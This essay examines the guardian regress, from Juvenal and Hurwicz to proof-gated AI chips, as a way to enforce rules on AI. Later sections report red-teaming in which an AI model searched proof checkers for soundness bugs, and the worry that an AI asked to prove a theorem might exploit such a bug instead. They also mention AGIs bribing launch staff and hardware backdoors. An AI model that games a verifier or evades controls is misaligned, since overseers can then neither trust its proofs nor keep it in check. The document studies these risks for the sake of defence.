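# Mathematical verification as the last link in a chain of enforcement

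## The guardian regress and what would end it

A rule that people can profit from breaking needs an enforcer, and an enforcer can often profit from ignoring violations. A tax inspector may take money to overlook hidden income, and the official who audits tax inspectors may take money to overlook the inspector's corruption. The guardian regress is the problem that each enforcer needs another enforcer, so the chain either never ends or ends in a person whom everyone else simply trusts.

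Most answers to the guardian regress rely on better people or better incentives. An idea from computer science is that the chain could instead end in a link that has no interests and makes no choices, such as a machine that checks a mathematical proof and does not act if the proof is wrong. This report calls such a link a non-agentic terminus. It would be most useful where every available guard has a stake in the outcome, as with rules for powerful AI systems, which would bind both companies and governments.

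### Juvenal, Glaucon and Hurwicz

The classic wording of the problem comes from *Satire 6*, the Roman poet Juvenal's long tirade against wives. When his old friends advise him to lock his wife indoors, he asks who will guard the guards, since a clever wife begins with them. An Oxford undergraduate found a longer version of the passage in a manuscript in 1899, though scholars still dispute who wrote it. In that version, the wife sleeps with the guards in return for their silence, and they cannot report her without incriminating themselves. Such collusion between guard and guarded is the part of the problem that later gave economists the most trouble.

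Some five centuries earlier, Plato's *Republic* had seemed to take the opposite view. In a passage on physical training, Socrates says that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk and not know where he is. His companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. They are discussing wine, and Glaucon's point is partly about the meaning of the word "guardian".

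Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota, compared Glaucon and Juvenal in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He took Glaucon to stand for the view that a city can trust its rulers, and Juvenal for the view that it cannot. A glance at the newspapers convinced him that modern guardians do need oversight. The open question was how far oversight can work, and he had some tools for it from mechanism design, the field for which he shared the prize. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a result somebody wants.

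### The true game

In this theory, a mechanism consists of a list of the moves open to each player and an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of moves. The players' preferences are not part of the mechanism, because a legislature can rewrite rules but can change preferences only indirectly, if at all. A mechanism together with the players' preferences over the results is a game.

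In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, the permitted moves are bids in envelopes, and the outcome function gives the painting to the highest bidder at the price bid. But a bidder can pay the clerk to steam open a rival's envelope. Hurwicz called the full set of feasible moves, legal and illegal, the true strategy domain, and the game people play over it the true game. The true game has its own outcome function because illegal moves have consequences too. At 90, Hurwicz told Twin Cities Business that whoever writes the rules must allow for players trying to cheat.

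On this account, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require that each illegal move be worse for the player than some legal move, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this requirement too strong, because an honest player surrounded by cheats may well lose by staying honest.

The apparatus also shows why a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone, does not enforce itself. Some economists had concluded that it does, because nobody gains by deviating, but Hurwicz disagreed. The definition compares each player's strategy only with the other strategies in the game, so if the game lists only permitted moves, the comparison leaves out cheating. Our bidder may have no better bid to make and still do better by opening the envelope. The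 economists' conclusion also assumes that somebody reliably hands the painting to the winner.

### An inspector and an auditor

A small example shows how the regress starts. *Corruption* (Mishra, 2004), a survey of the economics of bribery, describes a regulator who wants factories to limit pollution but cannot measure it at every site, so hires an inspector. The numbers here are invented. A factory saves 90 by polluting. The inspector always detects pollution and earns 20 for reporting it, and a reported factory pays a fine of 100.

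If everyone keeps to the permitted moves, the factory doesn't pollute, because polluting would lose it 10. In the true game, the inspector can take a bribe not to report pollution. Any bribe above 20 is worth more to the inspector than the reward for reporting, and the factory will pay up to 100. If they split the difference, the bribe is 60, and the factory pollutes and keeps 30.

So the regulator hires a second inspector, an auditor, who catches a bribed inspector half the time. An inspector she reports pays a fine of 180, so taking a bribe carries an expected loss of 90. It also means forgoing the reward of 20, so the inspector now wants at least 110 for silence. The rule holds because the factory will not pay more than 100.

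It holds if the auditor is honest. Suppose instead that she takes bribes, and that she too earns 20 for a report. When she catches the inspector, he would pay up to 180 to keep her quiet, and if they split the difference she takes 100. The inspector now risks paying 100 half the time instead of a fine of 180, so his price for silence drops to 70. The factory can afford that, so it pays a bribe of 85, pollutes, and keeps 5.

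| Who watches the inspector | Least the inspector accepts | Most the factory pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 100 | Bribe, pollution |
| An honest auditor | 110 | 100 | No bribe, clean factory |
| An auditor who takes bribes | 70 | 100 | Bribe, pollution |

The result does depend on how the auditor and the inspector bargain. An auditor who could extract the full 180 from the inspector would deter him as well as an honest one, though the regulator would never hear of the payment. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, complained that earlier models had ignored this recursion, in which an officer bargaining over a bribe must allow for a second bargain where he is the one paying.

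If the factory saves 90 by breaking the rule, paying the inspector 100 per report is enough to outweigh any bribe it would offer. But the inspector also earns 100 for accusing a clean factory. If the auditor catches half of all false accusations, the fine for making one must be at least 200. The auditor's own reward must then be at least 200, or a lying inspector could bribe her to stay silent. That reward tempts her to invent accusations herself, so her fine must be at least 400, and so must the reward of whoever checks her. The reward doubles with each checker and reaches 51,200 by the tenth.

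Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, turned this escalation into a theorem. The model is an endless line of monitors, each of whom can investigate the one before at some cost, skip the work, make up an accusation, or sell silence. A monitor who finds real wrongdoing reports it only if

Rₙ − αₙ₊₁Pₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁

where Rₙ is the monitor's reward, Pₙ₋₁ the punishment that the guilty neighbour would suffer, Pₙ the monitor's own punishment if the next monitor makes an accusation, and αₙ₊₁ the chance that the next monitor makes one wrongly. If the inequality fails, the two neighbours have more to gain together by burying the discovery. Combine this with the need to deter invented accusations, and rewards have to grow by at least a fixed factor at every step. If they stay under any ceiling at all, then no monitor anywhere in the line investigates truthfully in any equilibrium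 free of such deals. On these assumptions, Strulovici wrote, the answer to the old question is "no one".

The proof makes strong assumptions: monitors have no ethical motive, neighbours can always make a deal, and investigations sometimes miss. The growth factor exceeds one only because detection is imperfect, so if detection were perfect, the proof would no longer show that rewards must rise.

Other economists are less pessimistic. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that gives a monitor the right incentives even when only the monitor sees the evidence and checking takes effort. It suits tasks like airport security, where a principal can have people break the rules on purpose to test whether the monitor notices. The principal must still be trusted to keep promises and not collude with the people being tested.

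The kind of evidence also matters. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici 2020) compares a doping test with a mathematical proof. A doping control yields two blood samples, and testing a sample uses it up. Nobody can contradict the laboratory that tests the second sample, so it can report whatever suits it, and the prospect of a second test doesn't keep the first laboratory honest either. A proof, however, can be checked any number of times. Payments that reward checkers whom later checkers vindicate, and punish the rest, can then keep even selfish checkers truthful. Strulovici assumes that somebody faithfully delivers these rewards and punishments, which in practice requires another guardian. Still, the argument gives a reason to look to proofs in particular, whether or not machines check them.

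### Spikes and islands

Hurwicz did not think the regress was fatal. He noted that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available", but thought many rules hold well enough without one. Most of his reasons involve people: officials who believe in the rules, voters, and guards who watch each other in a circle. But the first item on his list is physical or mechanical arrangements that need no human guardian. He gave the examples of some parking lots, which have devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington state, which used to punish a culprit by leaving him without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore.

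He called this kind of enforcement perhaps the least important and did not say why, but the examples suggest some reasons. The spikes respond only to a car's position and direction, so they would puncture an ambulance's tires as well as a thief's. Few rules worth enforcing are that simple. The island holds the culprit without a jailer, but people had to judge him, row him there and keep their boats away afterwards. In both cases, the physical barrier does one narrow job within a system that people run.

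To be the last guardian, a device would have to do more than the spikes do. It must reach a verdict, telling a permitted act from a forbidden one even when the difference isn't just which way a car is pointing. It must also be hard to alter or bypass, or cheats will target it as the wife in Juvenal's satire targeted her guards. And it must have no interests of its own, so that it can't be bribed or threatened. The spikes meet this last requirement well, and they are tolerably hard to bypass, although a car can cross them on a plank. A good judge is far better at reaching verdicts, but has a salary, a career and perhaps a family to threaten. The case for mathematical verification is that a machine might be able to reach a judge's verdict, at least on questions that can be stated precisely, while being as impossible to bribe or threaten as the spikes.

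### Two regresses

Juvenal and the economists describe a regress of incentives, in which each guard needs another guard to stop him from cheating. Replacing the person in the last link with a device removes that problem, because a device can't be bribed. But it exposes a regress of reliability, which would arise even if everyone were honest. Somebody has to check that the device works. A test rig can show that the spikes come up when they should, but then somebody has to check the test rig.

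Repeated tests and independent copies can do much more against accidental faults in a device than against a corrupt inspector, who chooses when to fail and demands a larger bribe as the stakes rise. The difference shrinks once an opponent is looking for the fault, because the opponent can then choose when the device fails. The incentive problem can also return through the people who build and test the device, since they can be bribed too.

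### Some terms

A hypothetical AI chip runs a job only if the job carries a proof that it obeys the chip's rules. Even this short description relies on a few ideas from logic and computer security.

The rules have to be written as a specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. One line might forbid any job from using more than a certain amount of computation. A proof covers only what the specification states, not rules its writers forgot to include.

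A formal proof is an argument written in a fixed logical language, in which every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a rule on a short list. Checking a step takes no insight, so a fairly simple program can check proofs that it could never have found.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two different files that give the same one. If the chip stores the hash of its approved rules, it can detect a change of even one character in a copy of them.

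A digital signature is meant to show who approved a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is kept secret and used to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but it does not help in forging them. When a new set of rules has a valid signature, the chip can confirm that somebody used the right private key, but not whether that person was the owner or a thief, or was acting under orders.

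Finally, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, defines a trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that enforce its security policy. The word "trusted" is misleading. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* notes that it marks these parts as critical to security, which does not make them secure. If they fail, the guarantee could fail too. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, from a telecommunications standards body, adds that enforcement depends on the mechanisms being correct and protected against tampering, and on people entering the policy settings correctly. For the imagined chip, the trusted computing base includes at least the program that checks proofs, the circuit that blocks a job without one, the stored keys and hashes, and the people who type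 in the rules.

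## The argument that a device can be the last guardian

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, make the most ambitious case for ending the chain in a machine. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the guardian regress arises when they discuss nuclear weapons. Military personnel carry out the launch rules, and an AGI could probably persuade, bribe or blackmail some of them. Giving the decision to an AGI would hardly be safer, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose that secure hardware permit a launch only under precisely specified conditions.

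### Code, hardware and contracts

The basic unit of Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it will meet a certain specification. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis to provide modest guarantees, such as that a program never treats one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can now find proofs of much more.

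A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware applies before allowing an action. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction when its conditions hold, and a provable contract extends this idea to actions in the physical world. The hardware might check a signature or a proof before a drone takes off or a machine synthesises DNA. Any device that works under such a contract is provably compliant hardware. Provable meta-contracts limit how people can create or change other provable contracts. One might set a voting procedure for amendments, and another might require every contract to comply with local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine that the highest-level meta-contracts would encode basic human values.

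They compare the result to drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a drug must first prove to government-appointed experts that the drug meets safety standards. Society would set standards for AI in much the same way, but enforcement would be automatic, because makers of powerful chips would have to ensure that their chips ran only code with a proof of compliance. Officials would not approve individual programs, so nobody could bribe them to do so.

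They write that compliance with a provable contract is guaranteed because breaking it is physically impossible, "not by fear of sanctions from a court." In Hurwicz's terms, a fine changes the consequences of an illegal move, whereas a provable contract would remove the move from the true game. No monitor would need a reward, so rewards would not have to escalate up a chain of monitors.

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so the scheme can accept them from anyone. It would achieve little if only trustworthy people could supply them. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, as long as people write the checker and, as Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer, keep control of the specification. *Provably safe systems* concedes that nobody could follow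 a proof about a system as complicated as a large language model. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

In 2023 the main thing missing was a supply of proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave results for what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes the program and the proof. The AI succeeded on 27% of tasks in the programming language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems have become much better at proofs since then, so the argument now depends less on finding proofs than on the checker, the hardware and the rules.

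Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because their inner workings look too messy. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary programs that it can verify. This is the most speculative part of the plan, and a chip with modest rules doesn't need it.

### One job on the proof-gated chip

Suppose the AI chip that requires a proof with every job has two rules: a job may perform at most 3 trillion operations, and it may write only to its own block of memory. A laboratory wants to use a trained neural network to score 1,000 proteins. Each protein takes one pass through the network, which takes 2.1 billion operations.

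The proof can be fairly simple. Each pass performs the same list of multiplications and additions, whatever the protein, so the number of operations per pass is fixed. The program's counter starts at zero and goes up by one with each pass, nothing else changes it, and the program stops when it reaches 1,000. The total is therefore 2.1 trillion operations, which is under the limit. A similar argument shows that every address the program writes to lies inside its block. Neither proof requires anyone to understand why the network gives a protein a high score.

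The lab sends the program and the proof to the chip together. The chip first uses its stored hash to confirm that nobody has edited the rules. It then uses the rules and the program to work out the exact statement the proof must establish, which is that this program, on any input it accepts, stays within 3 trillion operations and its own memory. The chip must work out this statement itself, because otherwise the lab could attach a valid proof about a different program. The checker then goes through the proof line by line and outputs yes only if every line is valid and the last one is the required statement.

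If the check succeeds, a circuit lets the program load. The chip loads only a file whose hash matches that of the program it checked, so the lab can't switch programs after the check. The chip can also store the hash and skip the check next time, which *Provably safe systems* suggests as a way to save computation. The program then runs without a monitor. The proof covers every input in advance, so a monitor would have nothing to catch if the chip behaves as its designers think it does.

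Suppose the lab wants to score 2,000 proteins in one job. That takes 4.2 trillion operations, so no valid proof exists. The polluting factory could always look for an inspector who would take a bribe, but the lab has nobody it could pay for a proof. The lab can, however, submit two jobs of 1,000 proteins each. Both jobs obey the rules as written, so the rules are wrong if they were meant to limit the lab's total.

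The chip could check for things other than proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that stop working unless they keep receiving short-lived cryptographic tokens from a regulator. The regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on these tokens by no longer issuing them. That would be useful, but the regulator has interests and makes choices, so this version of the chip again leaves a human as the last guardian.

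### Five premises

As an answer to the guardian regress, the argument needs five premises.

1. The regress arises because guardians have interests and options.
2. A device that only computes has no interests.
3. Engineers can build the device so that breaking the rule is not among its possible actions.
4. Nobody can cheaply alter, bypass or replace the device.
5. The rule it enforces is the rule that people wanted.

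If all five premises hold, the chain can end in the device. The last premise is easy to overlook because a device can work perfectly even when that premise is false. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, gives the example of the September 11 hijackers, who got knives through airport security because the rules allowed blades of up to three inches. As far as anyone knows, the screeners did their job of keeping out guns and explosives. An incorruptible machine applying the same rules would also have let the knives through.

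The following sections test premises 3 to 5 against evidence. Premises 1 and 2 depend more on what guardians and devices are.

### Where the regress comes from

An inspector can be bribed because he wants money and is able to stay silent. If he lacked either the desire or the ability, the bribe wouldn't work. So premise 1 is right about the regress that troubled Juvenal and the economists, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes, which produce the regress of reliability.

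There may also be a regress of ability. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers using one AGI to supervise another. He argues that anything able to audit a general system must itself be a general system, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end, even if every supervisor is perfectly honest. The argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what a program does, not how its code looks. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

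The proof-gated chip avoids this problem because it only has to check a proof that somebody else has found, which is easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program obeys the rules. It blocks everything else, including harmless programs whose owners couldn't prove them harmless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that some programs are predictable despite Rice's theorem, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Omohundro argued similarly, in the discussion under Andrew Dickson's sceptical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that engineers needn't verify software in general because they can design their own software to be verifiable.

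Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as one of several methods that gain safety by giving something up. That seems fair, since the chip loses generality by never running some harmless jobs.

### Relying on a device without trusting it

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) makes premise 2 more precise by distinguishing trusting people from merely relying on them. We trust people when we depend on their good will, but we can rely on them because of their habits or fears. Kant's neighbours used his daily routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Shoppers who no longer trust each other after a poisoning scare can still rely on each other's fear of the new security guards.

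Much law enforcement works like those guards, by replacing trust with reliance on fear. But the guardian regress remains because, as Baier noticed, cooperation that rests on coercion still requires people to trust "the overseer with his whip to do his bit".

Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that trust differs from reliance because it involves commitment. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a chair, which doesn't betray the person sitting on it when it gives way. Baier's theory bases trust on good will instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports objections to it, one being that people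 trust strangers without presuming any good will. Premise 2 doesn't depend on which theory is right. A proof checker has no good will and makes no commitments, so on either account people can rely on it but can't trust it, and its failure wouldn't be a betrayal.

Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). The words "or artificial" matter here because an AI system that weighed the merits of each job might have aims of its own, and then somebody would have to guard it, even if it were a far better judge than a proof checker. Premise 2 covers only devices that compute a fixed function, which is one reason to keep AI out of the checker even if AI writes all the proofs.

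Baier thought that trusting people usually means leaving them some discretion. Even a child sent to post a letter may have to decide what to do if the mailbox is sealed, as mailboxes in Washington have been on Inauguration Day. The checker has no discretion, which prevents favouritism but also means that it will block an urgent medical job because of an error in one line of the proof.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust objects, because trusting something can mean no longer asking whether it will work. Climbers trust their ropes in this sense, and they feel something sharper than disappointment when a rope goes bad. This doesn't give the rope interests, so it doesn't refute premise 2. But it does identify a danger that a chain of checks may seem to end in a reliable device when it actually ends where people stopped asking questions. Climbers have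 to decide whether a rope is still safe after years of wear, however good it was when new, and people who rely on an old chip have to make the same decision about it.

Security engineers call a part "trusted" if its failure could break the guarantee, as in the term "trusted computing base". Anderson reserves "trustworthy" for a part that won't fail. In his example, an employee of the US National Security Agency who is caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. The checker on the chip is trusted in the engineers' sense, because the guarantee depends on it. So although a device might end the chain without a trusted person, the chain would still depend on a trusted part.

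| | Could its failure break the guarantee? | Could someone bribe or threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspector | Yes | Yes |
| AI that writes the proofs | No, if the checker works | Possibly |
| Proof checker on the chip | Yes | No |
| Designer of the checker | Yes, unless others catch the flaw | Yes |

### The maker behind the device

The designer is a problem for the argument. Tyre spikes have no interests of their own, but they serve those of the parking lot's owner. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Nguyen discusses, holds that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really blaming the company that made it. A corrupt designer could build a checker that accepts any job containing a secret phrase. A lab that had bribed the designer years earlier would not need to bribe anyone on the day, so the designer would be the last guardian, hidden behind the device.

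The best reply is that people can publish a device's design, whereas a human inspector's intentions are private and may change after the inspector is hired. A few hundred lines of code stay the same however often people read them, and the readers can include governments and companies that are eager to catch each other cheating.

A flaw in a design is also easier to prove than a bribe. Someone who accuses an inspector of corruption may be lying to collect a reward, and that risk drove up the rewards in Strulovici's chain of monitors. But a claim that a checker is rigged can be supported with a false proof that the checker accepts, and anyone else can run the same test. The public therefore needs only one competent reader to find the flaw and report it, even if most of the readers are dishonest.

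That is much less demanding than requiring an honest inspector, but it still depends on people. Anderson says security depends on the policy, the mechanisms, the assurance that they work, and the motives of those who guard and maintain the system. Somebody must have a reason to read the code carefully. Even then, readers can examine only the design, not the particular chip that runs the lab's job. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that puts a hidden capacitor on a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. If the manufacturer added the capacitor after publishing the design, the design would not reveal it.

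So premise 2 holds for the checker, though not for the people who design, make and maintain it. They can still corrupt the system, but only through something they build or change, where others have a chance of finding the corruption.

### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe from AGI. The first step of their argument relies on the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. It concerns first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about all or some objects of a given kind. A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. If T is a set of axioms and φ is a statement, the theorem can be written

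T ⊨ φ if and only if T ⊢ φ

The left side means that φ is true in every model of T, and the right side means that φ has a proof from T. So if φ has no proof, it is false in some model of T. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, since even the largest computers have only finitely many states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find out how to violate it.

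But the theorem shows only that φ fails in some model of the axioms, and that model need not be the actual world. Suppose the axioms describing the chip leave out that it wipes its memory between jobs. Then there is no proof that a job can't read the previous job's data, because the axioms also fit a chip that never wipes its memory. The real chip does wipe its memory, so nobody can violate the property even though it is unprovable.

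In this case the engineers can add the missing axiom, but that doesn't always work because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, first-order axioms with an infinite model always have unintended models too. For example, a program could search through every possible proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic and break the chip's rules only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never breaks the rules. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program is safe. The completeness theorem then gives a model in which the program breaks the rules, but it does so only after a step whose number is larger than every ordinary number, so an attacker would have to wait forever.

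The appeal to finiteness is meant to rule out such cases, and it does so for a single machine with a complete description. One can list every state the machine can reach and check that none breaks the rule, which is itself a proof. But the list can be too long to write. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, whereas the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The lab's program has a short proof because its loop is simple, but not every safe program is guaranteed to have one. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking a fixed finite system can be intractable in the worst case. A program may therefore have no flaw for an AGI to discover, even though the proof of this is too long for anyone to find or write down.

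Proof is more limited for guarantees about every finite machine. Gödel's theorem is about all models, including infinite ones, and it becomes false if only finite models count. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof Gumbau Mezquita gives turns any program into a sentence about a grid of times and memory cells. The sentence has a finite model exactly when the program eventually stops. If every statement true in all finite structures had a proof, one could run the program while searching for a proof that its sentence has no finite model. Eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. But Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can determine whether every program stops.

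Even where a violation exists, an attacker may have almost no chance of finding it. Anyone could in principle break into a computer by guessing a 128-bit key, but the chance of a correct guess is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. In their introduction, Tegmark and Omohundro say more cautiously that malicious AGIs would very likely find a vulnerability where no proof of safety exists. That may be true, but it is a judgement about attackers and software that no theorem of logic can establish.

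The proof-gated chip can run the jobs that carry a valid proof and block the others, without anyone having to claim that the others are dangerous. How many harmless jobs it blocks will depend largely on the rules. Programmers who know that there is a limit on operations or memory can usually write code with a short proof that it stays within the limit. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thought it equally feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but could not see how to prove, or even state formally, that a program will never set off an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet.

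## How a proof checker judges a prover it does not trust

Premise 3 is that engineers can build a device that cannot break the rule. For the proof-gated chip, this requires a checker that never accepts an invalid proof. The lab that supplies the proof may want to cheat, and its AI can try millions of variations, so the checker's verdict must depend only on the proof, not on the prover's competence or honesty.

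This is feasible because, as Tegmark and Omohundro noted, checking is much easier than finding. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, if ten moves are legal at every step of a proof, a blind search for a 30-step proof has 10³⁰ possible sequences to cover, while a checker given the right sequence examines only 30 steps.

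Good provers don't search blindly, but in practice producing a formal proof still takes far longer than checking one. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, a separate checker, nanoda, checks the whole library in 16 minutes.

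Very long proofs still take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof describes running out of memory almost at once. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof that a job stays within a limit on operations would be tiny by comparison.

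### A three-line proof

Suppose the chip's checker has one rule of inference: from a statement P and the statement "if P, then Q", a proof may conclude Q. It also has a list of statements that a proof may use without further justification. The lab submits this proof:

1. The job performs 2.1 trillion operations. (On the list.)
2. If the job performs 2.1 trillion operations, then the job stays within the limit. (On the list.)
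3. The job stays within the limit. (From lines 1 and 2.)

The checker searches its list for the exact strings of symbols in lines 1 and 2 and finds both. Line 3 cites the rule, so the checker makes three comparisons. Line 2 must have the form "if …, then …". The part after "if" must match line 1, symbol for symbol, and the part after "then" must match line 3. All three comparisons succeed. Finally, the checker compares line 3 with the statement the chip worked out for itself, finds that they match, and accepts the proof. The procedure doesn't depend on what an operation is or why anyone would limit operations.

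Now suppose the job scores 2,000 proteins and performs 4.2 trillion operations. The lab updates line 1 accurately and leaves lines 2 and 3 unchanged. Lines 1 and 2 are true, but the part of line 2 after "if" no longer matches line 1, so the checker rejects the proof. If the programmer had forgotten to include that comparison in the checker, it would have accepted the proof and the job would have run.

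An error of this kind, which lets a checker accept a proof of something false, is called a soundness bug. The usual way to demonstrate one is to prove False, the logician's name for a contradiction. A single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a proof has established both P and not-P. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true. If Q is "this job obeys the rules", the same argument works for every job, so someone with a proof of False could get any job approved on any chip that used the faulty checker.

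### Stored proofs and protected theorems

Proof assistants, the programs that people and AI systems use to build formal proofs, contain so much code for searching for steps and filling in details that nobody could vouch for all of it. Two established methods make errors in this code harmless.

One approach, the de Bruijn criterion, goes back to Automath, a language for mathematics that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed in the 1960s. It requires a proof assistant to write out a complete proof that a small, separate program can check. The proof assistant can then be complicated or buggy, because the small program will reject any invalid proof it produces. Anyone who distrusts the small program can write another and run it on the same file.

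The other comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, describes it in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a program can let only a few functions create a given type of data. In LCF that type is "theorem", and the functions are the rules of inference. The function for the rule above would take two theorems, make the three comparisons, and return either a new theorem or an error. These functions are the kernel. Other code can call them in any order but has no other way to produce a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof.

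The LCF design saves memory by not storing proofs, but the recipient then has to rerun the program that built the theorem, which is risky when the program comes from a stranger. The mathematician who compiled Anthropic's code put it in a sandbox first, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The de Bruijn criterion suits the proof-gated chip better, because all of the chip's proofs come from strangers and it can check a stored proof as data, without running it.

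Either way, the part that must be right can be small enough for a patient programmer to read. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has 300 lines of code. A commenter on Hacker News put the kernel of HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, at about 500 lines in a single file. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, has under 5,000.

### Seven proofs of False

Until recently, few people had much reason to attack a proof checker. Most users were mathematicians and engineers who wanted their proofs to be right, and an honest mistake rarely triggers a soundness bug. AI changed this. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in his blog post *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that some people began to wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might look for a bug instead.

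In March 2026 Stérin tried the attack deliberately. He had Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, use tips from experts to look for proofs of False in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq) and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, another Lean checker, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean and described in *Lean4Lean* (2024).

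Stérin cautioned that the tips gave the model more help with some checkers than with others, so these numbers don't rank the systems. A score of zero also shows only that one model, with certain tips, didn't find anything. By August, other people using newer models had found several soundness bugs in the official Lean kernel.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, answered such worries in a March 16 post, *Who Watches the Provers?* He argued that several independent kernels offer protection because a false proof would have to get past all of them. In June, weeks before the claim got a serious test, slides from Lean (2026) repeated the point that disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

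### The disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it, but it was wrong. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), and a corrected version came out the same day.

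The two checkers had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain complicated data type definitions. The old version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. Kumar's file passed both because the part that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version, which no longer had it, would have rejected the disproof.

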